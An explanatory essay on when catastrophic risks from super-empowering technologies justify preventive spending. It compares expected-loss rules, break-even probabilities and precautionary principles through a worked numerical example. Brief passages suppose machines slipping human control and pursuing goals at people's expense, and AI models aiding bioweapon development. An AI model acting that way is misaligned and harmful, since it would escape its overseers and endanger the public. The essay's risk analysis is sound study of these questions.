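# When the risk from a super-empowering technology warrants preventive action

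## The question and the technologies that raise it

A super-empowering technology lets an individual or a small group cause, deliberately or by accident, harm that once required the resources of a state. Genetic engineering is the usual example. A few trained people with a modest laboratory might eventually be able to make a pathogen that only a national weapons programme could have made fifty years ago. Since about 2000, scientists, philosophers and writers on security have argued over whether governments should act against such dangers before a disaster happens. Early action costs money and can restrict research or private life, and the disaster may never come. But a government that waits for proof of the danger may act only after a catastrophe, which here means an event that kills at least a million people or does comparable lasting damage.

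*Super-Empowering Technologies and Totalitarian Risks* (2009), a short blog essay, puts the question in a useful form. It lists five families of emerging technology (genetic, robotic, nanotechnological, neuroscientific and informational) and relies on expert opinion to estimate the danger. Martin Rees, who was president of the Royal Society when the essay appeared, had predicted in 2002 that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by 2020. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a poll of participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophe. By the essay's account, over half of those who answered saw at least a 30% chance that a single engineered pandemic would kill a million people or more before 2100, and at least a 10% chance that one would kill a billion. The survey was informal and its respondents had chosen to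 attend a conference on the subject, so it is better evidence of what worried experts thought than of what will happen.

The blogger asked "whether any super-empowering technology risk warrants preventive actions and/or mitigation preparations now", not whether biotechnology was the greatest danger.

People who discuss this tend to run three questions together: whether there is a risk, whether it is larger than other risks, and whether acting on it now pays. The existence of a risk is the easiest to establish. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, held that a risk exists for practical purposes as long as people cannot rule the bad outcome out on what they know, even if it later turns out to have been impossible. A ranking of risks takes more work, and the blogger did without one. Whether action pays depends on what a particular measure would achieve, which a ranking does not show. Take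 two invented risks, and count expected deaths (the number who would die, multiplied by the chance of the event):

- Risk A: 1,000,000 expected deaths a year, and no known measure lowers it.
- Risk B: 1,000 expected deaths a year, and a measure costing $1 billion a year would halve it.

Risk A is a thousand times larger, but money spent on it saves no lives. Money spent on B saves 500 expected lives a year at $2 million each, which is worth it to anyone who values a life at more than that. So acting on B can be worthwhile even though B is far from the greatest risk. Bostrom allowed for this when he wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if human action can change its probability much. Four days before the essay, the blogger had similarly reasoned that President Ford's much-mocked response to the American swine-flu scare of the 1970s may have been the right choice on the information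 he had, if the best science of the day gave a 2–20% chance of a pandemic.

### How the word and the list came about

The word "super-empowered" at first described people with global reach and had little to do with weapons. In *The Lexus and the Olive Tree*, a journalist's account of globalization from the turn of the century, Friedman described three balances of power: among states, between states and financial markets, and between states and individuals. He argued that open markets and computer networks now let some individuals act on the world stage without a government or a company behind them. Some were angry, such as Osama bin Laden, at whom the United States fired cruise missiles as though he were another country. Others were "quite wonderful", such as Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign to ban landmines and credited e-mail for her success in organising 1,000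 groups on six continents. By 2009 the word had come to be applied to technologies, and a blogger used it to describe the subject of *Brave New War*, John Robb's book on how such technologies would change global security.

The idea that knowledge itself could become a weapon owes more to Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) compared two groups of technologies. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons came largely out of government laboratories and tended to require rare materials, protected information or large-scale activity. Companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) for profit, and Joy expected that abusing them would require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication would amplify it, because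 an organism or a robot that copies itself can go on spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

Joy's language is still in use. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published a 20,000-word warning about the risks of AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He titled the section on destructive misuse "A surprising and terrible empowerment", a phrase that the blog post *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》* traces to Joy.

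Later writers added information technology to Joy's three technologies to form the acronym GRIN. Joy had spent years working on computer networks and considered replication there the lesser problem because at worst it disables a machine or takes down a network. The writer Kevin Kelly disagreed in *Dealing With Rogue Technologies*, on The Technium. He grouped digital copies with genes, robots and nanomachines because all four can reproduce, and he called GRIN an "ironic acronym". The journalist Joel Garreau also wrote about the GRIN technologies in *Radical Evolution* (2005). According to Bradley's *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, however, Garreau's subject was whether together they might take humans beyond their present nature. That concern is different from mass casualties, and it helps to explain why some of the technologies listed seem odd choices.

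Neuroscience came from a separate list. In December 2001, two American government bodies held a workshop on technologies for "improving human performance", and the organisers grouped nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science as NBIC. *The Strategy for Converging Technologies* (2003), from the Canadian campaign organisation ETC Group, mocked this as the "Little BANG", for bits, atoms, neurons and genes. The 2009 blogger gave no source for the five families, but they match GRIN plus the brain sciences from NBIC.

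### What people fear from each family

In genetics, the fear is a pathogen that spreads widely and kills a large share of those it infects. Someone could release it deliberately or by mistake. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead made a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

In nanotechnology, the fear is that a bacterium-sized machine could copy itself out of organic matter and consume the living world, the "gray goo" scenario. Joy worried that this could happen through a simple laboratory accident. Bostrom was more concerned about malice, because careful engineers could guard against accidents by making their machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild.

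In robotics, the fear is that machines will become more capable than people and displace them or pursue some goal at their expense. This is a loss of control, though an error may start it, as in Bostrom's example of a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to solve it.

Information technology has changed the most since Joy wrote. The feared harms now range from attacks on computer systems to AI models that help people make weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats malicious use, malfunction and loss of control as routes to these harms. It notes that in 2025 several AI developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a consensus statement from an international meeting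 of AI scientists in London in April 2026, which warns that AI is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. If that is right, the informational and genetic families of technology no longer pose separate risks.

The ETC Group feared that governments and firms would learn from neuroscience how to manipulate thoughts and emotions, much as biologists manipulate genes. Institutions that already hold power would cause the harm through deliberate policy.

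That last family fits the definition badly. A technology for controlling minds would strengthen the state or company that ran it, and the ETC Group describes no way for a lone individual to use it to kill a million people. The blogger may have listed it because of a second worry, the loss of privacy and liberty, to which neuroscience is plainly relevant. Robotics fits partially. The definition covers a small team building the machine by mistake, but a machine outside anyone's control doesn't empower anyone. Nanotechnology fits well in principle, but the dangerous device remains hypothetical. Joy thought the enabling breakthrough was likely within twenty years, and those years have passed without a publicly known self-replicating machine of the kind he described. Only genetics and information technology clearly fit the definition.

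### Distinctions the argument needs

The probability of a harm is separate from its severity, which Bostrom divides into scope (how many people the harm reaches) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). To compare harms that differ in both probability and severity, analysts use expected loss, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, then added up. The Oxford survey shows that a less likely harm can have a much larger expected loss. A 30% chance of a million deaths gives an expected loss of 300,000 lives, while a 10% chance of a billion deaths gives 100 million.

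That calculation requires a probability, and for some dangers nobody has a good one. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of millions of crashes. Under deep uncertainty, people can defend only a range or set of probabilities, not a single one. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* gives estimates of the chance that a biological catastrophe will drive humanity extinct within a hundred years, and they run from a little over 1 in 10,000 to perhaps 1 in 100. Even a precise figure may have little evidence behind it. Before the first atomic test, Joy recounts, physicists worried that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. Edward Teller, whose calculation had raised the alarm, later said that he could dismiss the possibility altogether. Bostrom advises using the best current estimate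 in such cases, since a decision has to be based on something. Others think that a best estimate drawn from so wide a range gives false reassurance, and much of the disagreement in this field begins with this question.

Preventive action lowers the chance that a catastrophe begins, as when a company that makes DNA to order refuses to supply the genes of a dangerous virus. Preparedness means measures taken beforehand to lower the harm if one does begin, such as a stock of masks or a vaccine factory on standby. The blogger's "mitigation preparations" are a form of preparedness.

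Finally, some choices are irreversible. Kelly observes that society usually tests an invention by using it, and people drop it if they dislike it. But if a technology can reproduce itself, people may be unable to reverse even its first full trial. Developers of open-weight AI models, for example, already cannot recall them after release, because anyone can download the trained parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. This dilemma is close to the 2009 question, and it exists only because some mistakes on each side are hard to reverse.

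### The standing example

The views that follow are easier to compare on one case with fixed numbers. The case is invented:

- A technology could cause an event that kills 100 million people.
- The yearly chance of that event is either one in a million or one in a thousand. Nobody knows which, and the decision-maker gives the lower figure 95% credence (degree of belief) and the higher figure 5%.
- A preventive programme that costs $10 billion a year would cut the chance by a fifth, whichever figure is right.
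- The decision-maker values a life at $10 million, for illustration.

Both probabilities have rough counterparts in the published guesses. One in a million a year comes to about 1 in 10,000 over a century, near the bottom of the range that 80,000 Hours gives for extinction. One in a thousand a year comes to almost 10% over a century, about what the Oxford respondents gave for an engineered pandemic with a billion dead. (Those are worse events than the one in the example, so the match is loose.)

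The example is also simpler than real cases. It considers only two possible probabilities and gives them weights of 95% and 5%, and someone who takes deep uncertainty seriously will object to those weights first. It also leaves out the technology's benefits, the programme's effect on liberty, and the other uses of $10 billion.

There are five competing answers. The first is to act whenever the loss a programme is expected to avert exceeds its cost. Supporters of the second distrust such estimates when the odds are unknown and would guard against the worst case. Joy, who wanted scientists to give up some lines of research, is among them. The third is to fund research first and to set in advance the observations, or triggers, that oblige a government to act. Kelly gives the fourth, which is to let the technology develop under close watch and correct its harms as they appear. Supporters of the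 fifth would spend the money on defences and preparation because they expect prevention to fail eventually.

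## Acting when the expected loss averted exceeds the cost

Governments already judge road barriers and air-pollution limits by the deaths they should prevent. Analysts estimate that number, multiply it by what the government will spend to prevent one death, and recommend the measure if the product exceeds its cost. Supporters of the expected-loss rule would judge a programme against engineered pandemics in the same way:

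Act if (fall in probability) × (loss) is greater than cost.

Their best argument is that any other rule wastes lives. Suppose a government will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death on the roads, but turns down a pandemic programme that would prevent expected deaths at $5 million each. It could save twice as many people per dollar, in expectation, by moving money from roads to pandemics. Someone who defends the refusal has to explain why a death counts for less when millions of others die at the same time. Risk aversion doesn't explain it, because risk-averse people usually pay extra to avoid a huge loss. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) hold in *Probing the Improbable* that, with or without risk aversion, a chance of some harm is at least as bad as its expected loss.

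The probabilities will often be rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay comparing AI risk with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, agrees with Bostrom that decision-makers have to use them anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that refuses to quantify a danger must still decide how much to spend on it, and spending nothing makes sense only if the danger is small or nothing would help.

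### The break-even probability

The rule can work without an exact probability. It is enough to know whether the true figure lies above or below the point at which a programme pays for itself. If the programme removes a fixed share of the risk, then

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss).

In the standing example, the loss is 100 million lives valued at $10 million each, or $1,000 trillion. The programme removes a fifth of the risk, and a fifth of the loss is $200 trillion. Dividing the $10 billion cost by $200 trillion gives a break-even probability of 1 in 20,000 a year.

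The cost of prevention and the expected loss have to be measured over the same period. Moving people away from coasts to escape tsunamis would save many lives, but the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2006) concludes in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that in most places it would probably cost more than it was worth, because the yearly cost of protection has to be compared with the yearly expected loss, not the total.

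The decision-maker averages the two possible probabilities by credence, which gives about 1 in 19,600, just above break-even.

| | Credence | Yearly chance | Expected lives saved a year | Value of those lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower figure right | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | $0.2 billion |
| Higher figure right | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | $200 billion |
| Average | | about 1 in 19,600 | 1,019 | $10.19 billion |

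The programme's expected benefit exceeds its cost by $190 million a year. About 98% of that benefit comes from the case she thinks has only a 5% chance of being true. The programme therefore meets the rule even though she will most likely spend $10 billion a year to save 20 expected lives, or $500 million per life.

Under this rule, uncertainty about the size of a risk is therefore no reason for inaction. The rule uses the average estimate of the risk rather than the most likely one, so someone who ignores a risk because its chance is probably one in a million has misapplied it. A single high estimate can dominate the average even if few people believe it.

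The benefit only narrowly exceeds the cost, though. If her credence in the higher figure were 4% instead of 5%, the benefit would fall to $8.2 billion, which is less than the programme's cost. The benefit would also be less than the cost if she valued a life at less than about $9.8 million. I doubt that anyone can tell a 5% credence from a 4% one in a case like this.

 

Supporters can answer that a mistake this close to break-even causes only a small net loss by the rule's own measure, and that many real programmes are far from break-even.

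### When the estimate itself may be wrong

The lower figure in the example might come from a careful scientific report. Ord and colleagues, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. A report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound, and the reasoning may have failed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

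P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million, so the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Even if the report's own estimate were much smaller, the overall probability could not fall below one in a million.

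Assuming that only one argument in a thousand is flawed may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Flaws can enter through the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew of radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

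Their main case is the particle collider. Critics feared that high-energy collisions might produce a stable black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis for the collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put the strangelet risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound. Other bounds varied with their assumptions. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) reports that Brookhaven's team gave 1 in 500,000 a year, with alternative cases of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion.

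The safety argument had a gap. It relied on the survival of planets and stars, but observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see much the same evidence even if planets were often destroyed. Brookhaven had run its collider for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the problem. Their corrected bound on the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

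For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. If a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown this, and they wanted more work on the question than the latest safety report contained. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole study, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^-40. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, that figure is far too small to describe anyone's actual confidence, because the safety argument behind it could be flawed.

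The argument's weak point is the chance of disaster given a flaw. The floor rises and falls with that chance, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it is. A failed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. In the standing example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster given a flaw would only double the lower figure, to about two in a million, far short of break-even. With one in a hundred for each, the floor alone would be 1 in 10,000, twice the break-even probability. So the argument can settle the matter only for someone who has a view on how dangerous the technology would be if the experts were wrong. Independent lines of argument lower the floor, and Ord and colleagues praise the CERN black-hole study for offering three, each covering the possible failure of the one before.

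### Applying the rule to real risks

Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) covers asteroids, collider accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. When he had no probability for a disaster, he inferred one from what the government was already spending to prevent it. In a talk reported by Reason magazine, he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million a life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. Anyone who thinks an attack is more likely than that has a reason to ask for more spending.

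This reverses the break-even calculation and assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If it removes only a fifth, the implied probability is 1 in 100,000. The method also doesn't estimate how much more risk another billion dollars would remove, which a decision to raise the budget depends on.

Posner's valuations vary too. Walsh (2017), in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids*, reports that he valued a life at $2 million, so an asteroid strike killing 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion. With a 1 in 250,000 chance of a strike each year, the expected annual loss is $12 billion. But a hostile review in Mises Daily quotes his figure for human extinction as $600 trillion, which is under $100,000 per person and a fifth of the cost of the smaller disaster. Parson thought the book made a persuasive case that these risks deserve more attention, but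 that Posner had developed his framework thinly and applied it unevenly.

For biological extinction, the result depends mostly on the probability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, priced a century of better health systems worldwide at $250 billion and assumed that these would cut the risk of extinction by 1%. They estimated that risk in three ways:

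- The Oxford survey's median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100.
- Figures for laboratory accidents from the firm Gryphon Scientific, scaled up to include deliberate misuse and research outside the United States, gave a 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these would end humanity, which makes the yearly extinction risk at most about 1 in a million.
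- In past attacks with chemical and biological weapons, a tenfold rise in deaths made an attack about three times rarer. Extending that pattern to attacks that kill 5 billion people, and assuming that a tenth of those lead to extinction, gave 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for biological warfare, from the record of past wars, gave 0.5 in a million.

At a discount rate of 5% a year, which gives distant generations almost no weight, the survey figures imply a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life saved. This is below the $100,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote as reasonable for healthcare in rich countries. The accident figures imply $330,000 to $16 million, and the extrapolations from past violence imply about $190,000 for terrorism and $500,000 for warfare. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the break-even risk at about 1 in 10,000 a year, and only the estimate from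 the informal survey is that high.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider more likely disasters and count only American lives. They put the chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI kills at least 5 billion people at 1.85% per decade, based mostly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Such a disaster would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

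Much depends on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast set of worlds like this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the assumption more than it supports it. But counting only Americans now alive, the package would break even by removing just 4% or so of the risk they estimate. Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

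The rule can also determine how much to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models people who give up consumption for ten years to lower a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. They should increase spending until the last dollar costs as much as the expected gain in survival is worth. In his baseline, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's entire GDP would remove a quarter. With a life valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%, because then even the first dollar costs more than it returns.

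Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs, but it was zero in a third of them. Someone who doesn't know which run resembles reality needs the single budget that does best across all of them, which could be higher or lower than 8.1%. Jones had to guess how well safety spending works, and he let it range from useless to almost fully effective.

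### Whether the case needs the far future

Many writers on extinction appeal to the enormous number of people who might live later. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, accepts that argument but doubts that it will move most people. He cites a study in which people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8% a year, which makes one life saved today worth about 2,200 saved then.

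He thinks that most preventive measures can be justified without counting benefits to the far future. Nearly all the catastrophes that researchers have identified could happen soon, so prevention benefits people now alive, and many measures bring other benefits, such as better public health. The exceptions are measures with very high costs, and his example for emerging technologies is relinquishment. The case for Joy's proposal to give up whole lines of research may therefore depend on far-future benefits, while the case for screening DNA orders does not.

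Shulman and Thornley add that the longtermist argument, which gives overwhelming weight to future generations, would justify building sealed underground colonies and paying large salaries to researchers who agreed to work on something else. In a democracy, voters would reject a government that taxed them to fund such measures.

The weight given to future people matters most where the probability is low. If Millett and Snyder-Beattie count future generations in full, all three of their estimates pass easily, at between 12 cents and $1,600 per year of life. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a simulation study by economists in Taiwan, also gives future people equal weight in its baseline. It finds substantial benefits from halving all human-caused catastrophic risk over the next century, and smaller ones at higher discount rates. Those benefits still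 have to be compared with the cost of halving the risk. The study also cites a review of measures against ordinary disasters, with a median benefit-cost ratio of about 4 to 1, and notes that most models treat each hazard separately. According to American Economic Association coverage of work by Martin and Pindyck, treating hazards separately is a source of error when several catastrophes threaten at once.

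### Objections and replies

Counting the far future opens the rule to the objection that it is fanatical, meaning that it favors giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you an astronomical reward. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can increase the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

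Some of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures come close to this. At their lowest estimate, the programme cuts the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 6 billion, and it looks worthwhile only because they count about 10^16 years of future life as at stake. If the same $2.5 billion a year were spent on healthcare at $100,000 per year of life, it would buy 25,000 years of life with near certainty.

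*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. The break-even probability in the standing example isn't tiny either. At 1 in 20,000 a year, it is about two-fifths of an American's yearly chance of dying on the road. Ord and colleagues have a different reply for absurd cases, such as the fear that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if you don't drop it, so the expected losses cancel. Neither reply answers the objection for a programme whose whole value comes from a one-in-billions change in probability and a distant population.

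Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, found a related problem in the economics of climate change. *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* quotes the journalist Ronald Bailey, who summarises Weitzman's "dismal theorem" as the claim that some consequences would be so disastrous, however unlikely, that cost-benefit analysis should not apply. The problem arises from fat tails, where the probability of a loss shrinks more slowly than the loss grows. Weitzman's own model concerns consumption that falls towards zero, but death tolls show the same effect. Suppose the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is 1 divided by the square root of *x*, roughly the pattern in the terrorism data above. An attack a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer. If no attack can kill more than a million people, the expected toll is about 2,000 per attack. If the limit is 8 billion, it is about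 180,000. With no limit, the expected toll is infinite, and the rule would approve any expense that lowered the risk at all.

A death toll among the living does have a limit, so the sum stays finite, but its size depends heavily on where that limit lies. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist, objected to the theorem's implications. Bailey reports in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* that, by Nordhaus's calculation, the theorem implies the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike, which values the loss at a trillion trillion dollars. People spend far less than that. Posner took low spending as a sign that people neglect catastrophes, while Nordhaus took it as a sign that they don't regard the loss as unlimited. Actual budgets are good evidence against an infinite value, but they do little to show that current spending is enough.

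The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the common assumption that prevention is worth more in a more dangerous world. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century. If the risk is 20%, surviving this century gives humanity an expected five centuries of life, including this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, which adds a tenth of a century. If the risk is 0.1%, surviving this century gives an expected thousand centuries, but cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points, which again adds a tenth of a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely adds one century, because later dangers remain.

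This makes the largest estimates much smaller. If the Oxford survey's 2% risk recurred every century, humanity could expect about 5,000 more years, not the million or so that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation assumes. Their lowest cost estimate would rise from 12 cents to about $25 per year of life, which is still cheap. Defenders of the larger estimates reply that the danger may be temporary. Jones cites work on a "time of perils", when humanity is advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. If such a period ends, surviving it could secure a very long future. Recurring risk hardly affects calculations that count only people now alive, since most of them would still live out their lives at a risk of 1.85% a decade.

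## Guarding against the worst case when the odds are unknown

In the running example, the programme passes at 5% credence in the higher figure and fails at 4%. Supporters of precaution think that with a new technology the decision-maker usually has no evidence for either number. They argue that a rule based on probability can't guide a decision when nobody can defend a probability estimate.

She could keep the expected-loss rule by treating the two figures as equally likely. The programme's benefit would then be about $100 billion a year, ten times its cost. But if she adds a third possible figure, say 1 in 100 million, and weights all three equally, the benefit falls to about $67 billion, although she has learned nothing. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of mistake the "tuxedo fallacy", according to *Precautionary Principles*, a survey of the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia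 of Philosophy. People who commit it reason as if they were in a casino, where the odds are known.

Supporters also cite the history of asbestos. Regulators disregarded its danger while there was no proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

### What the principles have in common

Most precautionary principles have three parts: a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), an evidence condition (how strong the evidence for it must be) and a response. The usual examples of a weak and a strong version are two texts from the 1990s. Governments adopted the weak one at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, and about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the strong one at the Wingspread meeting.

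| | Rio Declaration (1992) | Wingspread statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Evidence | May fall short of full scientific certainty | May leave cause and effect partly unestablished |
| Response | Do not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures; the activity's proponents bear the burden of proof |

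The Rio text rules out one excuse for inaction, that the science is unsettled. In the standing example, an official could still reject the programme as poor value at $10 billion. Under the Wingspread text, some precaution is due, and developers must show, to some agreed standard short of certainty, that their technology is safe. Shifting the burden of proof also gives companies more reason to look for harm, since they have little reason to look when they can sell a product until someone proves it harmful.

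Some writers apply precaution to the interpretation of evidence. Scientists usually take more care to avoid announcing an effect that doesn't exist than to avoid missing a real one. For a regulator deciding whether a substance is safe, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. Toxicologists already allow for this when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. The division is a safety margin, not a claim that people are 100 times more sensitive, and toxicologists can replace it when they have better data. Critics worry that discounting reassuring evidence will distort science in the long run, which is a good reason to confine the practice to regulation.

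### Maximin and minimax regret

Neither text is precise enough to settle a case, so some philosophers have borrowed rules from decision theory that don't require probabilities. Under maximin, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, she compares each option's possible results with those of the best choice she could have made had she known the facts, and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

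For the standing example, the table gives the expected loss per year, including the cost of the programme:

| | If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 | If the chance is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the programme | $10.8 billion | $810 billion |
| Do nothing | $1 billion | $1,000 billion |

Her worst case is $810 billion with the programme and $1,000 billion without it, so under maximin she runs it. If the chance is one in a million, running it wastes $9.8 billion a year. If the chance is one in a thousand, doing nothing forgoes $190 billion. The larger regret comes from doing nothing, so under minimax regret she also runs the programme. Neither calculation uses the 95% or the 5%.

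Maximin gives this answer only if she applies it to expected losses. If she applied it to actual outcomes, she would do nothing. The programme lowers the chance of the event without ruling it out, so the worst outcome is that she pays for it and 100 million people die anyway, which is $10 billion worse than the same deaths without the programme.

Hansson gives an example with the same structure, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. He scores the death of the lake at −12 and the side effect at −5. The worst result is −17 with treatment, because the lake may die anyway, and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without.

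The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret partly because it can support a measure that may not work. Hansson defends maximin and accepts what it implies for the lake: doing nothing is the cautious choice, because the worst outcome of treatment is worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing. His reading is awkward for super-empowering technologies, because almost any preventive measure may fail, so even a small cost would be enough to reject it.

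The most she could pay also depends on the rule. For a programme that removes a fifth of the risk, the limit is $10.19 billion a year under the expected-loss rule, about $100 billion under minimax regret and $200 billion under maximin applied to expected losses. In this example, minimax regret gives the same answer as 50% credence in each figure, and maximin the same answer as certainty that the higher one is right. So someone who rejects the 5% credence for lack of evidence and then adopts maximin will act as though she held a much stronger opinion. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues, against one version of maximin, that using equal probabilities with the expected-loss rule gives the same results wherever that version applies, and also covers cases where it doesn't.

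Defenders can reply that one can act as if the worst figure were true without believing it, much as a toxicologist can apply a factor of 100 without believing that it describes human bodies. That seems right to me, but the decision then depends on which figures count as possible. If the highest credible chance were 1 in 25,000 a year, the programme would save at most $8 billion, and under maximin she would turn it down.

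### When the worst case should decide

Nobody should follow maximin everywhere. It would have people give up a large and nearly certain gain to avoid a tiny chance of ending up slightly worse off. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
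2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. People can afford the premium, but they may be unable to bear the loss of a house.

The standing programme is less like insurance than it seems, because it leaves four-fifths of the risk in place. The yearly chance of 100 million deaths could still be 1 in 1,250. Anyone who finds 1 in 1,000 unacceptable is unlikely to accept that, so the programme does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. Gardiner's conditions better suit a measure that removes the danger, such as giving up the technology. But such a measure may fail the second condition, because people may care a great deal about the benefits they would give up. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a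 reply to Gardiner, questions whether any single rule captures what people mean by precaution. It instead offers several practices from navigation, which it says do not form a scale from weak to strong.

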